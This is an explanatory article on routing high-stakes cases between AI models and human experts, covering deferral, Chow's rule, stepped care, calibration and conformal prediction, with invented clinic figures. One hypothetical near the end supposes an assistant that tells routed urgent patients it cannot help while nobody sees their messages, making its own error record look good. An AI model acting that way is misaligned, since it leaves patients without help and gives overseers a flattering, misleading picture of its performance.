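# Routing Decisions Between AI Models and Human Experts to Make High-Stakes Help Safer

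## What it means to route a case between models and people

Routing means choosing who or what handles a case. A service needs a way to route requests for help when it can answer them in several ways, some quick and cheap, others slow or scarce. In health care, receptionists, triage nurses and family doctors have long done this sorting. Software now does part of it, and some cases go to AI models.

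A company might run its chatbot on a fast model for everyday conversation while a separate program scans the messages for signs that the user is in distress. When the program detects such signs, a slower model that reasons at length before replying writes the next answer. OpenAI began testing a switch of this kind in ChatGPT in 2025.

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Some have tried using software to score each mammogram for risk, so that one radiologist reads the low-scoring images and two read the high-scoring ones.

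A therapy service for depression usually has far fewer therapists than patients. It offers some patients guided self-help (a workbook or online course with short calls from a coach) and others a full course of psychotherapy. England's public service, now called NHS Talking Therapies, works roughly this way. According to *Developing stepped care treatment for depression (STEPS)*, a 2014 trial protocol, most of its patients received the lighter treatment, and around 30% either went straight to intensive therapy or moved up to it later.

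### The parts of a routing policy

All of these services have the same few parts. A *handler* is any model or person that can take a case and decide it. The *first handler* is the one that gets a case unless something sends it elsewhere. In these services, it is the everyday chat model, the single radiologist or the self-help coach. The *router* is the rule or model that chooses the handler for each case. In the chatbot it is the distress detector, and in screening it is the risk score together with its cut-off. In the therapy service it may be a questionnaire, or a clinician who uses a questionnaire and a twenty-minute phone call.

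The *receiving handler* is the model or person the case passes to. This is the slower model for the chatbot, a psychotherapist for the therapy service, and the pair of radiologists for screening. The radiologists count as one handler because their two readings lead to one decision. Every receiving handler has limited capacity. Computing power limits the slower model, reading hours limit the radiologists, and the number of trained therapists limits the therapy service, often severely.

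A *routing policy* consists of the router, its thresholds, the receiving handlers and their capacity. The term is deliberately broad, so if a clinic loses two therapists and the wait for psychotherapy doubles, the clinic has a different routing policy even if it still uses the same questionnaire.

AI can fill any of these positions. The screening software decides how many people will look at a woman's mammogram, not whether she has cancer. In the chatbot, every part is a model, and no one has to see the conversation.

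### Deferral, abstention and their relatives

Suppose a woman fills in a therapy service's online form. She reports two months of low mood and poor sleep, and leaves the question about self-harm blank. A model reads the form and recommends either guided self-help or psychotherapy.

*Abstention* means that the model declines to give a recommendation, whether or not anyone else takes the case. If the screen then shows the woman an error message and a link to a help page, nobody has her case. *Deferral* means that the model passes the case to another handler, usually a person, so a clinician would get the form and choose her treatment. Much of the technical literature describes abstention without specifying what happens to the case afterward. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) define a system that can abstain as a predictor joined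 to a "rejector". The system outputs either a prediction or an empty symbol, and they add that a human expert could take over the task from there.

Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons for abstaining. In *ambiguity rejection*, the information on the form is not enough to determine the answer. For example, past patients with forms just like hers may have done well on self-help about half the time. More records of the same kind would not help, but an answer to the question she left blank might. In *novelty rejection*, the case is very different from anything in the training data, as it would be if she had written in a language that almost none of the earlier patients used.

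In a *cascade*, a cheap handler tries first, and a stronger one takes over if the first result looks unreliable. For example, a small language model reads a form, and if a check gives its answer a low score, a larger model reads the same form. If that answer also scores badly, the form goes to a clinician. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses "routing" for a single choice of model and treats cascading as a related, sequential method. In the wider sense of "routing", a cascade is one kind of routing policy, in which the router takes a draft answer into account.

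The service also has to decide how treatment will run over the following months. Under *stepped care*, most patients start with light treatment, staff track their progress, and those who do not improve move to more intensive treatment. The woman gets the workbook and the calls, fills in a symptom questionnaire every week or two, and moves to psychotherapy if her scores have not fallen after, say, eight weeks. Under *matched care*, the service chooses the intensity for each patient at the start, so if a clinician thinks self-help is unlikely to work for her, the clinician books a therapist immediately. When the service uses a risk score to make that choice, the approach is usually called *stratified care*.

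Matched care resembles a one-off choice between models, and stepped care partly resembles a cascade. But a cascade discards the small model's bad answer within seconds, before the woman sees it, whereas she loses two months if the first step of stepped care fails. De Witte, Best and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Model for Mental health Access and service use (CoMMA)*, warn that repeated failures at the lower steps can demoralise patients and may lead more of them to drop out. The advantage of stepped care is that the decision to move her up is based on how she responded to treatment, while matched care relies on a forecast.

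Many services mix one-off choices with cascades. De Witte and colleagues note that services called stepped care often send severe or complex cases directly to intensive therapy. Moslem and Kelleher find that working AI systems also often combine the two approaches.

### Counting what a router does

Suppose the intake model decides alone for most patients and a clinician decides for the rest. To see how well the router works, a panel of experts reviews 1,000 forms, including those that went to the clinician, and records whether the model's recommendation was, or would have been, right. The counts are invented.

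| | Model keeps the case | Case goes to the clinician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the first handler keeps, here 830 of 1,000, or 83%. *Selective risk* is the error rate on the cases it keeps, here 20 of 830, or about 2.4%. The model would have been wrong on 10% of all 1,000 forms. Neither figure means much alone, because a service can push selective risk close to zero by letting the model keep only a few very easy cases.

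*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with a condition that a test picks out, and *specificity* is the share of cases without it that the test does not pick out. The router tests for forms the model would get wrong. It picks out 80 of the 100 such forms, a sensitivity of 80%, and leaves 810 of the other 900 with the model, a specificity of 90%. A radiologist's sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom she calls back for further tests, and her specificity is the share of women without cancer whom she does not call back. A screening study can report both pairs of numbers, and a programme whose router has high sensitivity for the software's mistakes may still have poor sensitivity for cancer.

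*Exploring the cost-effectiveness of a Dutch collaborative stepped care intervention*, a study of mental health services, calls routing mistakes "misallocation", meaning that a service over-treats milder cases and under-treats more serious ones. In the table, the 90 needless referrals correspond roughly to over-treatment, and the 20 wrong decisions that left a case with the model include the under-treatment. Most *missed cases* will be among those 20. A missed case is one that needed the receiving handler's attention and suffered harm or delay without it. Some of the 20 will come to no harm, since a patient who wrongly gets the workbook may recover anyway. And one of the 80 forms that the router correctly sent to the clinician can still become a missed case if it sits in a queue for too long.

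Many routers rely on some measure of the model's confidence, so their decisions depend heavily on *calibration*, the agreement between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In cases where a well-calibrated model's stated confidence is 90%, its recommendation is right about nine times in ten. Calibration can worsen under *distribution shift*, when the cases, models or people involved differ from those the router was designed for.

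Shift can cause harm even when the router performs as before. Suppose the service opens to teenagers, and the model would now be wrong on 300 of every 1,000 forms. With sensitivity still at 80% and specificity at 90%, the model keeps 690 forms and gets 60 of them wrong, so selective risk rises from 2.4% to 8.7%. The number of forms sent to the clinician rises from 170 to 310.

### Two traditions

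The technical tradition began with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on recognizing numerals on cheques and similar documents. In a 1957 paper, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow added the option of rejecting a character when the signal was ambiguous, assigned a loss to each kind of outcome, and derived the decision rule with the lowest expected loss. In its simplest form, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls Chow's rule, the machine rejects a case when the probability of the likeliest answer falls below a threshold. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow, by then at IBM, examined the trade-off between errors and rejections. Rejection also discards some answers that would have been correct, like the 90 forms in the table, and Chow showed that avoiding each further error takes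 more rejections as the error rate falls. Rejected characters went to a second scan or to manual inspection, but the 1970 analysis assigned the same loss to every rejection, regardless of how well the inspector would do.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty for deferring with the decision-maker's own error on each deferred case. They placed a model and an outside decision-maker in sequence and scored the pair on the final decision. They called this *learning to defer*, which means training a router on records of both model and human decisions so that it compares the two. The older approach is the special case in which the human is equally reliable on every example. Their evidence came from partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, because records of real decisions were hard to obtain.

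Stepped care developed separately, in the treatment of high blood pressure. Jerome, Xakellis and colleagues (1995), in *Initial Medication Selection For Treatment Of Hypertension In An Open-Panel HMO*, date it to the mid-1970s, and in 1977 a US expert committee recommended that doctors begin with a diuretic and add other drugs as needed. By then a very large trial of the approach was already under way. The Hypertension Detection and Follow-up Program Cooperative Group (1979), in *Five-year findings of the hypertension detection and follow-up program*, randomly assigned 10,940 people either to a systematic stepped programme or to referral to doctors in their community. After five years, 6.4% of the stepped group had died, compared with 7.7% of the referral group. The trial compared a whole organised programme with ordinary care, so the difference can't be credited to the steps alone. Sobell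 and Sobell (2000), in *Stepped Care as a Heuristic Approach to the Treatment of Alcohol Problems*, adapted stepped care from other areas of health care as a set of decision rules for treating alcohol problems, and England later organised its national talking-therapy service around it.

### When routing makes help safer

Both traditions lead to the same claim, which a trial can test. Routing makes a service safer only if the receiving handler does better than the first handler on the cases the router sends it and those cases arrive in time.

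The invented counts illustrate the first condition. The model would have been wrong on 80 of the 170 forms that went to the clinician. If the clinician gets 30 wrong, the service makes 50 errors instead of the 100 the model would have made alone. If the clinician gets 90 wrong, the total is 110, so routing has increased errors even though selective risk is 2.4% in both cases.

A clinician's overall record is not enough to decide whether to route a case to them, because the router sends a selected set of cases, often harder ones. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma-detection model that does badly on tumours without pigment. Passing these tumours to a doctor does harm if the doctor is even worse at detecting them. A clinician's accuracy may also vary with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading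 mammograms, in which specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. For 1,000 women without cancer, those rates would mean about 173 and 283 false alarms. The gap could be smaller or larger in daily practice than in a workshop.

Whether routing makes help safer also depends on what it is compared with. The chatbot's router adds a second model, so the natural comparison is with the everyday model answering everyone. The screening router removes the second reader for some women, so the fair comparison is with two readers for everyone. Most of the risk in screening then comes from the low-scoring mammograms that only one radiologist reads. That radiologist has to do about as well on them as two would, unless the hours saved prevent more harm elsewhere.

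De Witte and colleagues describe a study in which Australian adolescents with anxiety and depression waited an average of about 100 days for an appointment and 128 days for a psychiatrist. Even if a router correctly sent every severe case to a psychiatrist, those patients would still go about four months without treatment. Some of them might do better with guided self-help in the first week.

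## Deciding when a case should be handed over

A patient writes to her clinic that her calf has been sore since a long flight. An AI assistant reads the message first and can either answer it or pass it to a nurse. Suppose that on messages like hers the assistant would be wrong 10% of the time and the nurse 2% of the time. Passing the message on would make an error less likely, but it would also do some harm, because it takes the nurse away from other work and the patient may have to wait.

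The decision is a comparison of two expected harms. Let *e*₁ be the first handler's chance of error on this case, *e*₂ the receiving handler's, *H* the harm an error would do, *c* the cost of the handover and *d* the harm of the delay. If the first handler keeps the case, the expected harm is *e*₁ × *H*. The service should pass the case on when

*e*₁ × *H* > *e*₂ × *H* + *c* + *d*

If an error does 100 units of harm, the assistant's answer has an expected harm of 10 units and the nurse's has 2. Handing over is worthwhile if the nurse's time and the wait together count for less than 8 units. If the nurse can't read the message until Monday and the wait alone counts for 9, the assistant should answer now, even though it is five times as likely to be wrong.

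*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the rule, which allows any form of loss for the model's and the expert's answers. It hands a case over when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least a set penalty for handing over. For a fixed model, no other rule has a lower expected total of losses and penalties. When the penalty is zero and all errors are equally bad, the rule only compares whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right, as in Mou and colleagues' version.

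### Chow's rule as a special case

Chow's rule comes from replacing the right-hand side of the inequality with a fixed amount, *k*, and measuring harm so that an error counts as 1. The first handler should then pass a case on when its chance of error is above *k*. Because it always gives the most likely answer, its chance of error is one minus that answer's probability (the highest class probability). So it should pass a case on when the highest class probability is below 1 − *k*.

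*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2. At that cost, the machine answers only if the most likely answer has a probability above 80%, whether that probability is 88% or 96%. The paper assumes a cost below 0.5 because, with two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so at any higher cost the machine would never reject anything.

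Madras and colleagues identified a special case in which the receiving handler is equally reliable on every case. Here, *k* is that handler's expected loss plus the penalty for the handover. Designers can easily make this assumption of equal reliability without noticing. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a cascade that uses only the first model's confidence in effect treats the second model's chance of error as constant.

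Suppose nurses are wrong on 15% of messages on average and the penalty for a handover is 0.05, so *k* is 0.20. On a question about an unusual drug combination, the assistant has a 30% chance of error and the nurse 35%. The assistant hands the question over under Chow's rule, because 0.30 is more than 0.20, but keeps it under the full rule, because 0.30 is less than 0.35 + 0.05. On a question about a healing wound, the assistant has a 15% chance of error and the nurse 1%. The assistant keeps this question under Chow's rule, because 0.15 is less than 0.20, but hands it over under the full rule, because 0.15 is more than 0.01 + 0.05.

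Chow's rule remains a sensible choice when the receiving handler is about equally good at everything, or when nobody has records of its performance. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The next section covers how to get usable confidence scores.

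### When one mistake is much worse than another

A single *H* is too simple for most clinics. The assistant can treat an urgent message as routine, which is a miss, or a routine one as urgent, which is a false alarm. Accuracy gives both errors equal weight, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out. If 2% of messages are urgent, a program that labels every message routine is 98% accurate even though it misses every urgent one.

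Let *p* be the probability that a message is urgent, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Calling the message routine has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and calling it urgent has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Calling it urgent has the lower expected harm when *p* is above *F* / (*M* + *F*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 10%.

The same formula can be used to infer from someone's choices how they weigh the two kinds of error. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That doctor would biopsy at a risk of 10% or more, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. A man who would accept a biopsy only at a risk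 of 20% or more regards a missed cancer as four times worse.

When a nurse is available, the assistant can pass a message on instead of calling it urgent or routine itself, and the unequal harms of its errors affect which messages it should pass on. Suppose again that a missed urgent message does nine times the harm of a false alarm, which counts as 1, and that review by a nurse who never errs counts as 0.45 per message, including the delay. If one message has an 8% chance of being urgent, the assistant would call it routine, at an expected harm of 0.72, so the nurse should read it. If another has a 60% chance, the assistant would call it urgent, at an expected harm of 0.40, and can keep it. The assistant is 92% sure of its first answer and only 60% sure of its second, so a router that passed on the least confident answers would send the nurse the wrong message.

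In this example, the nurse should read every case with a 5% to 55% chance of being urgent. If a miss and a false alarm each carried a penalty of 1, and a nurse's review a penalty of 0.2, the range would be 20% to 80%.

### A clinic with 10,000 messages a month

An imaginary clinic gets 10,000 messages a month, of which 200 are urgent. Working alone, the assistant misses 40 of the urgent messages. Nurses have time to read 1,500 messages a month, and they miss 5% of the urgent ones they read. For simplicity, the table leaves out false alarms.

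| Policy | Messages nurses read | Urgent ones among them | Missed by nurses | Missed by the assistant | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Nurses read 1,500 at random | 1,500 | 30 | 1.5 | 34 | 35.5 |
| Router picks the 1,500 | 1,500 | 96 | 4.8 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Nurses read everything | 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The router's 1,500 messages include 36 of the 40 urgent ones that the assistant would miss, along with 60 urgent ones that it would catch. A random 1,500 would include only 6 of the 40.

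The router misses fewer urgent messages than nurses who read everything, although the assistant alone misses 20% of urgent messages and nurses miss 5%. This is because the router leaves the assistant with 104 urgent messages that it mostly gets right. The assistant misses 4 of them, and nurses would have missed about 5. The handover does some harm on the 60 urgent messages that the assistant would have caught, because nurses miss 3 of those. The router's total of 8.8 missed messages is too close to the nurses' 10 for the difference to matter much in one clinic. The much larger difference between 8.8 and 35.5 comes entirely from which messages the nurses read.

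Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, found a similar pattern in real records. Doctors and a neural network had graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%, while the best division of the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The doctors had a lower chance of error than the network on only about 5% of the images. Part of the gain came because each image sent to the network left more doctors' grades for the rest. The researchers reused existing grades, so no doctor worked with images divided this way.

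### How the gain can disappear

The clinic's gain depends on whether the router can predict the assistant's mistakes, whether nurses do better than the assistant on the messages they get, whether they have time to read those messages, and whether someone takes every message the assistant declines.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proved that some routing policy beats full automation whenever people do better than the model on any group of cases. Finding that group is harder, because the ideal rule depends on the right answer and on what the person would say, and neither is known when a message arrives. If nothing in the messages indicates which ones the assistant will get wrong, the router can only choose at random, and the clinic is back to 35.5 misses.

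*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) found a case like this in film recommendations, using a confidence score based on the number of past ratings. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, raising the cut-off made the remaining predictions less accurate as often as random abstention did. A router can also do worse than chance. If the assistant is confident about all 40 of its misses, the nurses might get none of those and instead get 60 urgent messages that the assistant would have caught. They would miss 3 of the 60, for a total of 43 misses.

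The nurses' 5% miss rate is an average, and it may not hold for the messages the router sends them. Suppose all ten of the urgent messages that nurses would miss are among the 40 that the assistant would miss, perhaps because those patients describe chest pain as indigestion. Nurses would then miss a quarter of those 40, or about 9 of the 36 that the router sends them. The total number of missed urgent messages would rise from 8.8 to 13, compared with 10 if nurses read everything.

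The average may be optimistic. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites emergency-department research in which staff rated about 23% of cases as less urgent than they were, although a South Korean study found 5%. These are shares of all patients, so they can't be used directly as a miss rate for urgent messages. But if the clinic's nurses missed 23% of urgent messages, sending them 1,500 messages at random would result in 40.9 misses in total, slightly more than with the assistant alone. The router would still reduce the total to about 26.

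Now suppose illness cuts the nurses' capacity to 500 messages while the router still sends 1,500. If the nurses read in order of arrival, they reach about 32 of the 96 urgent messages and the other 64 stay in the queue. If those 64 count as missed, the total is 69.6 missed cases. This is far worse than having no router, because the assistant would have handled 40 of the queued messages correctly. If unread messages went back to the assistant in time, the total would be 29.6.

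A better response is to send fewer messages. Okati and colleagues showed that when human capacity is limited, the best policy ranks cases by how much the model's expected loss exceeds the human's. It hands over cases from the top of the ranking until capacity runs out or the human no longer has an advantage, so the cut-off has to change with staffing.

When nurses differ in ability, deciding each case separately also fails, because every message would go to the best nurse. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) instead assign a whole batch of cases at once, with a limit for each person. In tests on bank fraud with nine simulated analysts, this cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. They stress that balancing work over a month is different from balancing it each day. The clinic's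 1,500 messages a month average about 50 a day, but a Monday could bring 120, so a monthly limit alone could still leave nurses overloaded that day.

Finally, suppose the assistant responds to the router's 1,500 messages by saying that it cannot help and that the patient should contact a clinician, and nobody at the clinic sees those messages. The assistant's own record would look very good, with 4 missed cases in the 8,500 messages it answers, but the 96 patients with urgent problems among the other 1,500 would have to find help elsewhere. The policy would do better than the assistant alone only if more than 62% of them found it in time. If none did, the clinic would have 100 missed cases.

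### Who sets the weights

Someone has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a clinic often does so by choosing a product, whether or not anyone there has discussed the question. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compares two programs that screen photographs of the retina. RetCAD missed 10.6% of patients who needed a referral and had a false-positive rate of 5.2%. IDx-DR missed only 0.7% but had a false-positive rate of 31.0%. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients need a referral, IDx-DR finds 99 more of them than RetCAD and raises 2,322 more false alarms. It is then the better choice only if missing a patient is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm.

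Professional bodies tend to set limits instead of weights. For trauma patients, the American College of Surgeons recommends less than 5% undertriage (sending badly injured people to too low a level of care) and accepts 25–35% overtriage, according to *Suboptimal prehospital decision-making for referral to alternative levels of care*. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives a Dutch limit of 10% for undertriage and says no inclusive trauma system meets these limits while keeping overtriage acceptable. Ambulance experts who met in 2003 could not agree on an acceptable error rate for sending patients to other kinds of care. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports that its developers found no authoritative standard for their kind of system, so they chose their own limits, including less than 5% undertriage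 for urgent cases and less than 30% overtriage.

Limits give no guidance when a service can't meet both. They can also make small differences look decisive. For example, the clinic's router misses 4.4% of urgent messages and would pass the surgeons' test, while nurses who read everything miss 5% and would narrowly fail it.

People disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases partly because the two errors affect different people. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women said they would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, and one said she would rather go to an extra appointment. Radiologists who had to review false alerts from software that detects brain bleeds were less willing to accept them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 12 of 65 agreed that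 false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the extra reviewing time outweighed the benefits.

Neither patients nor radiologists see all the harm that errors cause. The time a radiologist spends on one patient's false alarm is time that other patients don't get, and the radiologist does not live with a missed cancer. This is a good reason for the organisation responsible for the service to set the weights, after asking both patients and staff, and to publish them. Leaving them at a vendor's default setting hides the choice. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* asked family doctors how many urgent referrals of patients without cancer they would accept for each cancer found, and the clinic could ask its nurses and patients a similar question.

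The answers will differ, but often not enough to change the decision. Vickers and colleagues advise first agreeing on a range of reasonable weights, then checking whether one policy is best across the whole range. If the best policy changes within the range, they would call its benefit unproven or limit the claim to people with particular preferences.

In the clinic, the router uses 1,500 nurse readings to prevent 31.2 misses, or about 48 readings per miss. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 readings and someone who says 1,000 should both prefer the router to the assistant alone. But they would disagree about hiring more nurses, because another 1,500 readings could prevent at most 3.8 more misses, which is at best about 395 readings per miss. Flores and colleagues average performance over a range of conditions to get a single score, which is useful for comparing models, but a clinic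 choosing a policy also needs to know when a disagreement about how bad a miss is would change its choice.

People may also disagree about whether a machine's error should count the same as a person's. Raghu and colleagues allow more weight to be given to machine errors, which may be harder to notice and correct. If each miss by the assistant counts as 1.3 misses by a nurse, the router loses its advantage over nurses reading everything. If it counts double, the router's total is 12.8 and the total for the assistant alone is 80, which strengthens the case for routing over full automation. On the retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues could pick out 44% of the images on which the network made no errors. If that held for new patients, no extra weight on machine errors would justify sending those images to a doctor, but the absence of errors on one set of images can't show that the true error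 rate is zero.

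## Estimating when a model will be wrong

The handover rule depends on *e*₁, the first handler's chance of error on the case. Nobody knows that number when a message arrives, so a router has to use a score as a proxy.

### Where the scores come from

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and the simplest confidence score is the highest of these, which needs no extra computation. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the probability of the words it generated, which some commercial services don't reveal. A classifier's probabilities have to add up to one even when a case is unlike anything in its training data, so a message in an unfamiliar language still gets a top answer, sometimes with a probability of 99%.

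A designer can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, which adds only a few words of output and works with any chat model. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested both scores by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with only 6. The median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and the probability of the chosen option was similarly insensitive to the number of frames. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it has. This matters less for routing than the medians suggest, because the cut-off that held errors to about 9% with all the frames did the same with six, although coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

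A designer can also run several models, or one model several times, and measure how far the answers agree. An ensemble of five separately trained models takes about five times as much computation to train and run. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, avoids the extra training by comparing versions of a single model saved at different points in training. With a language model, a designer can ask the same question repeatedly. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) applies this method to systems whose inner workings are hidden, and uses a small set of cases with known answers to estimate how often the most common answer is acceptable. Agreement is misleading when every run makes the same mistake. For example, five models trained on the same records may all classify a patient's chest pain as indigestion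 because she describes it that way.

Finally, a designer can train a separate model on a record of the first model's mistakes. This second model takes little compute to run, but training it requires many cases with known answers, and past mistakes may not predict later ones well. Doku trained a predictor of this kind to identify the film ratings that a recommendation model would predict least accurately. A common measure of such a predictor is the *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad prediction as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Doku's predictor scored 0.71 on its training data and 0.62 on later ratings.

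A weak predictor of a model's errors can still be useful. Doku used predicted errors to choose which later ratings to leave out, and leaving out 25% lowered the model's typical error on the rest from 1.027 to 1.016 stars. Using disagreement among five models lowered it more, from 1.024 to 1.001.

### Calibration is not ranking

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 messages and gets 900 right, and a scoring method gives every answer a confidence of 90%. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which messages a nurse should read. If she has time for 200, the router can only pick at random, and she will see about 20 of the 100 errors.

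Another method gives 800 of the messages a confidence of 98% and the other 200 a confidence of 58%. The assistant is right on 784 of the 800 and 116 of the 200, so this score is perfectly calibrated too. But a nurse who reads the 200 low-scoring messages sees 84 of the 100 errors. The two scores differ in *ranking*, or discrimination, which is how well a score puts wrong answers below right ones. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.5 for the constant score and about 0.86 for this one.

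A router that sends nurses a fixed number of messages a day needs good ranking but not calibration. A router that compares expected harms also needs calibration, because it multiplies the chance of error by the harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures ranking and calibration separately and adds the *Brier score*, which combines them. The Brier score is usually the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the two methods above score 0.090 and 0.064.

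Improving a model's calibration often doesn't change how its answers rank by confidence. Engineers commonly reduce overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that this improved calibration but not ranking, and proved that no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can close the gap between a real router and one that rejects every wrong answer before any right one.

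Recent AI agents show the same split. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models, while their ability to separate tasks they will complete from tasks they will fail has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. So when a vendor claims that a model is well calibrated, a clinic still knows little about whether the model's confidence can pick out the messages a nurse should read.

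### Reading a threshold off ten cases

A *risk–coverage curve* shows how selective risk changes as the first handler keeps more cases. To build one, a designer sorts past cases by the handler's confidence, from highest to lowest, then adds them one at a time and computes the error rate among the cases kept so far. Here are ten invented cases.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage if this is the last case kept | Selective risk |
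|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.86 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.72 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.61 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

If the service can accept a selective risk of 15%, the highest coverage that meets the limit is 70%, so the threshold is 0.80. The model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 83% but an accuracy of only 70%. This method does not require calibrated confidence because it sets the threshold from observed errors, but it does require enough cases. One error in seven is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%, so a real service would need at least hundreds of cases.

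Ortiz's 300 questions gave a smoother curve. The error rate was 23.6% with nearly all of them kept and 9.4% with 63.7% kept.

For the ten cases in the table, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 sends two more cases to a person but increases selective risk from 14% to 20%, because the model was right on both. Doku's "confidence gate theorem" shows that raising the threshold never makes the kept cases less accurate if and only if no band of confidence has higher accuracy than all the cases above it combined. A band that does is an *inversion zone*, like the one between 0.80 and 0.90. Inversion zones are also ruled out by the stricter condition that, of any two cases, the one with higher confidence is at least as likely to be right. Designers can check both conditions on past cases that the model did not train on.

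Some inversion zones come from a badly built score. In an advertising dataset, Doku's hand-tuned score sorted sessions into three tiers, and sessions in the low tier led to purchases more often than those in the middle tier (9.3% against 6.9%). A simple statistical model using the same information ordered the tiers correctly.

In other cases the score measures the wrong thing. Doku distinguishes *structural* uncertainty, where the model has seen too few similar cases, from *contextual* uncertainty, where something has changed that the model can't detect. A count of past records worked well for structural uncertainty. For film-goers new to the system, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the model left out up to 25% of its predictions. The same kind of count failed on later ratings, as described in the previous section, and Doku attributes that failure to contextual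 uncertainty. Doku presents the link between the type of uncertainty and whether abstention works as a hypothesis that fits these tests, and only the condition on bands has a proof.

A router can meet the condition without being useful. The constant 90% score meets it because there are no bands to compare. Doku also tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways, and found no inversion zones, with accuracy rising from 23% in the lowest band to 94% in the highest. But the model was right on only 35% of stays overall, and a threshold that raised its accuracy to 86% left it with only 8% of the stays. The condition also doesn't cover the accuracy of the receiving handler, who may do worse than the model on the other 92%.

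### Conformal prediction and risk control

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the clinic's assistant sorts messages into routine, same-day and emergency. The clinic takes 99 past messages that have known correct categories and were not used to train the assistant. For each message, the clinic computes one minus the probability the assistant assigned to the correct category, so a high number means the assistant did badly. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers, say 0.85.

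For a new message, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 15%. If the probabilities are 95%, 4% and 1%, the set has one member and the assistant can keep the message. If they are 60%, 30% and 10%, the set has two members and the message goes to a nurse. The 90th position comes from a formula. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted failure rate α, the clinic rounds (*n* + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number and takes the number in that position, counting from the smallest. The calculation is trivial, so most of the work is in obtaining the labelled cases.

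Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, state the guarantee as

Pr(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

where *X* is the new case, *Y* its right answer and *C*(*X*) the set. It holds for any model, however poor, though a poor model will produce large sets. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from one month's messages are exchangeable, but last winter's messages and this summer's usually are not. In tests on engineering data with a target of 95%, Lawal and colleagues found that conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% on random draws, whereas under severe shift the methods that always gave an answer averaged between 40% and 75%.

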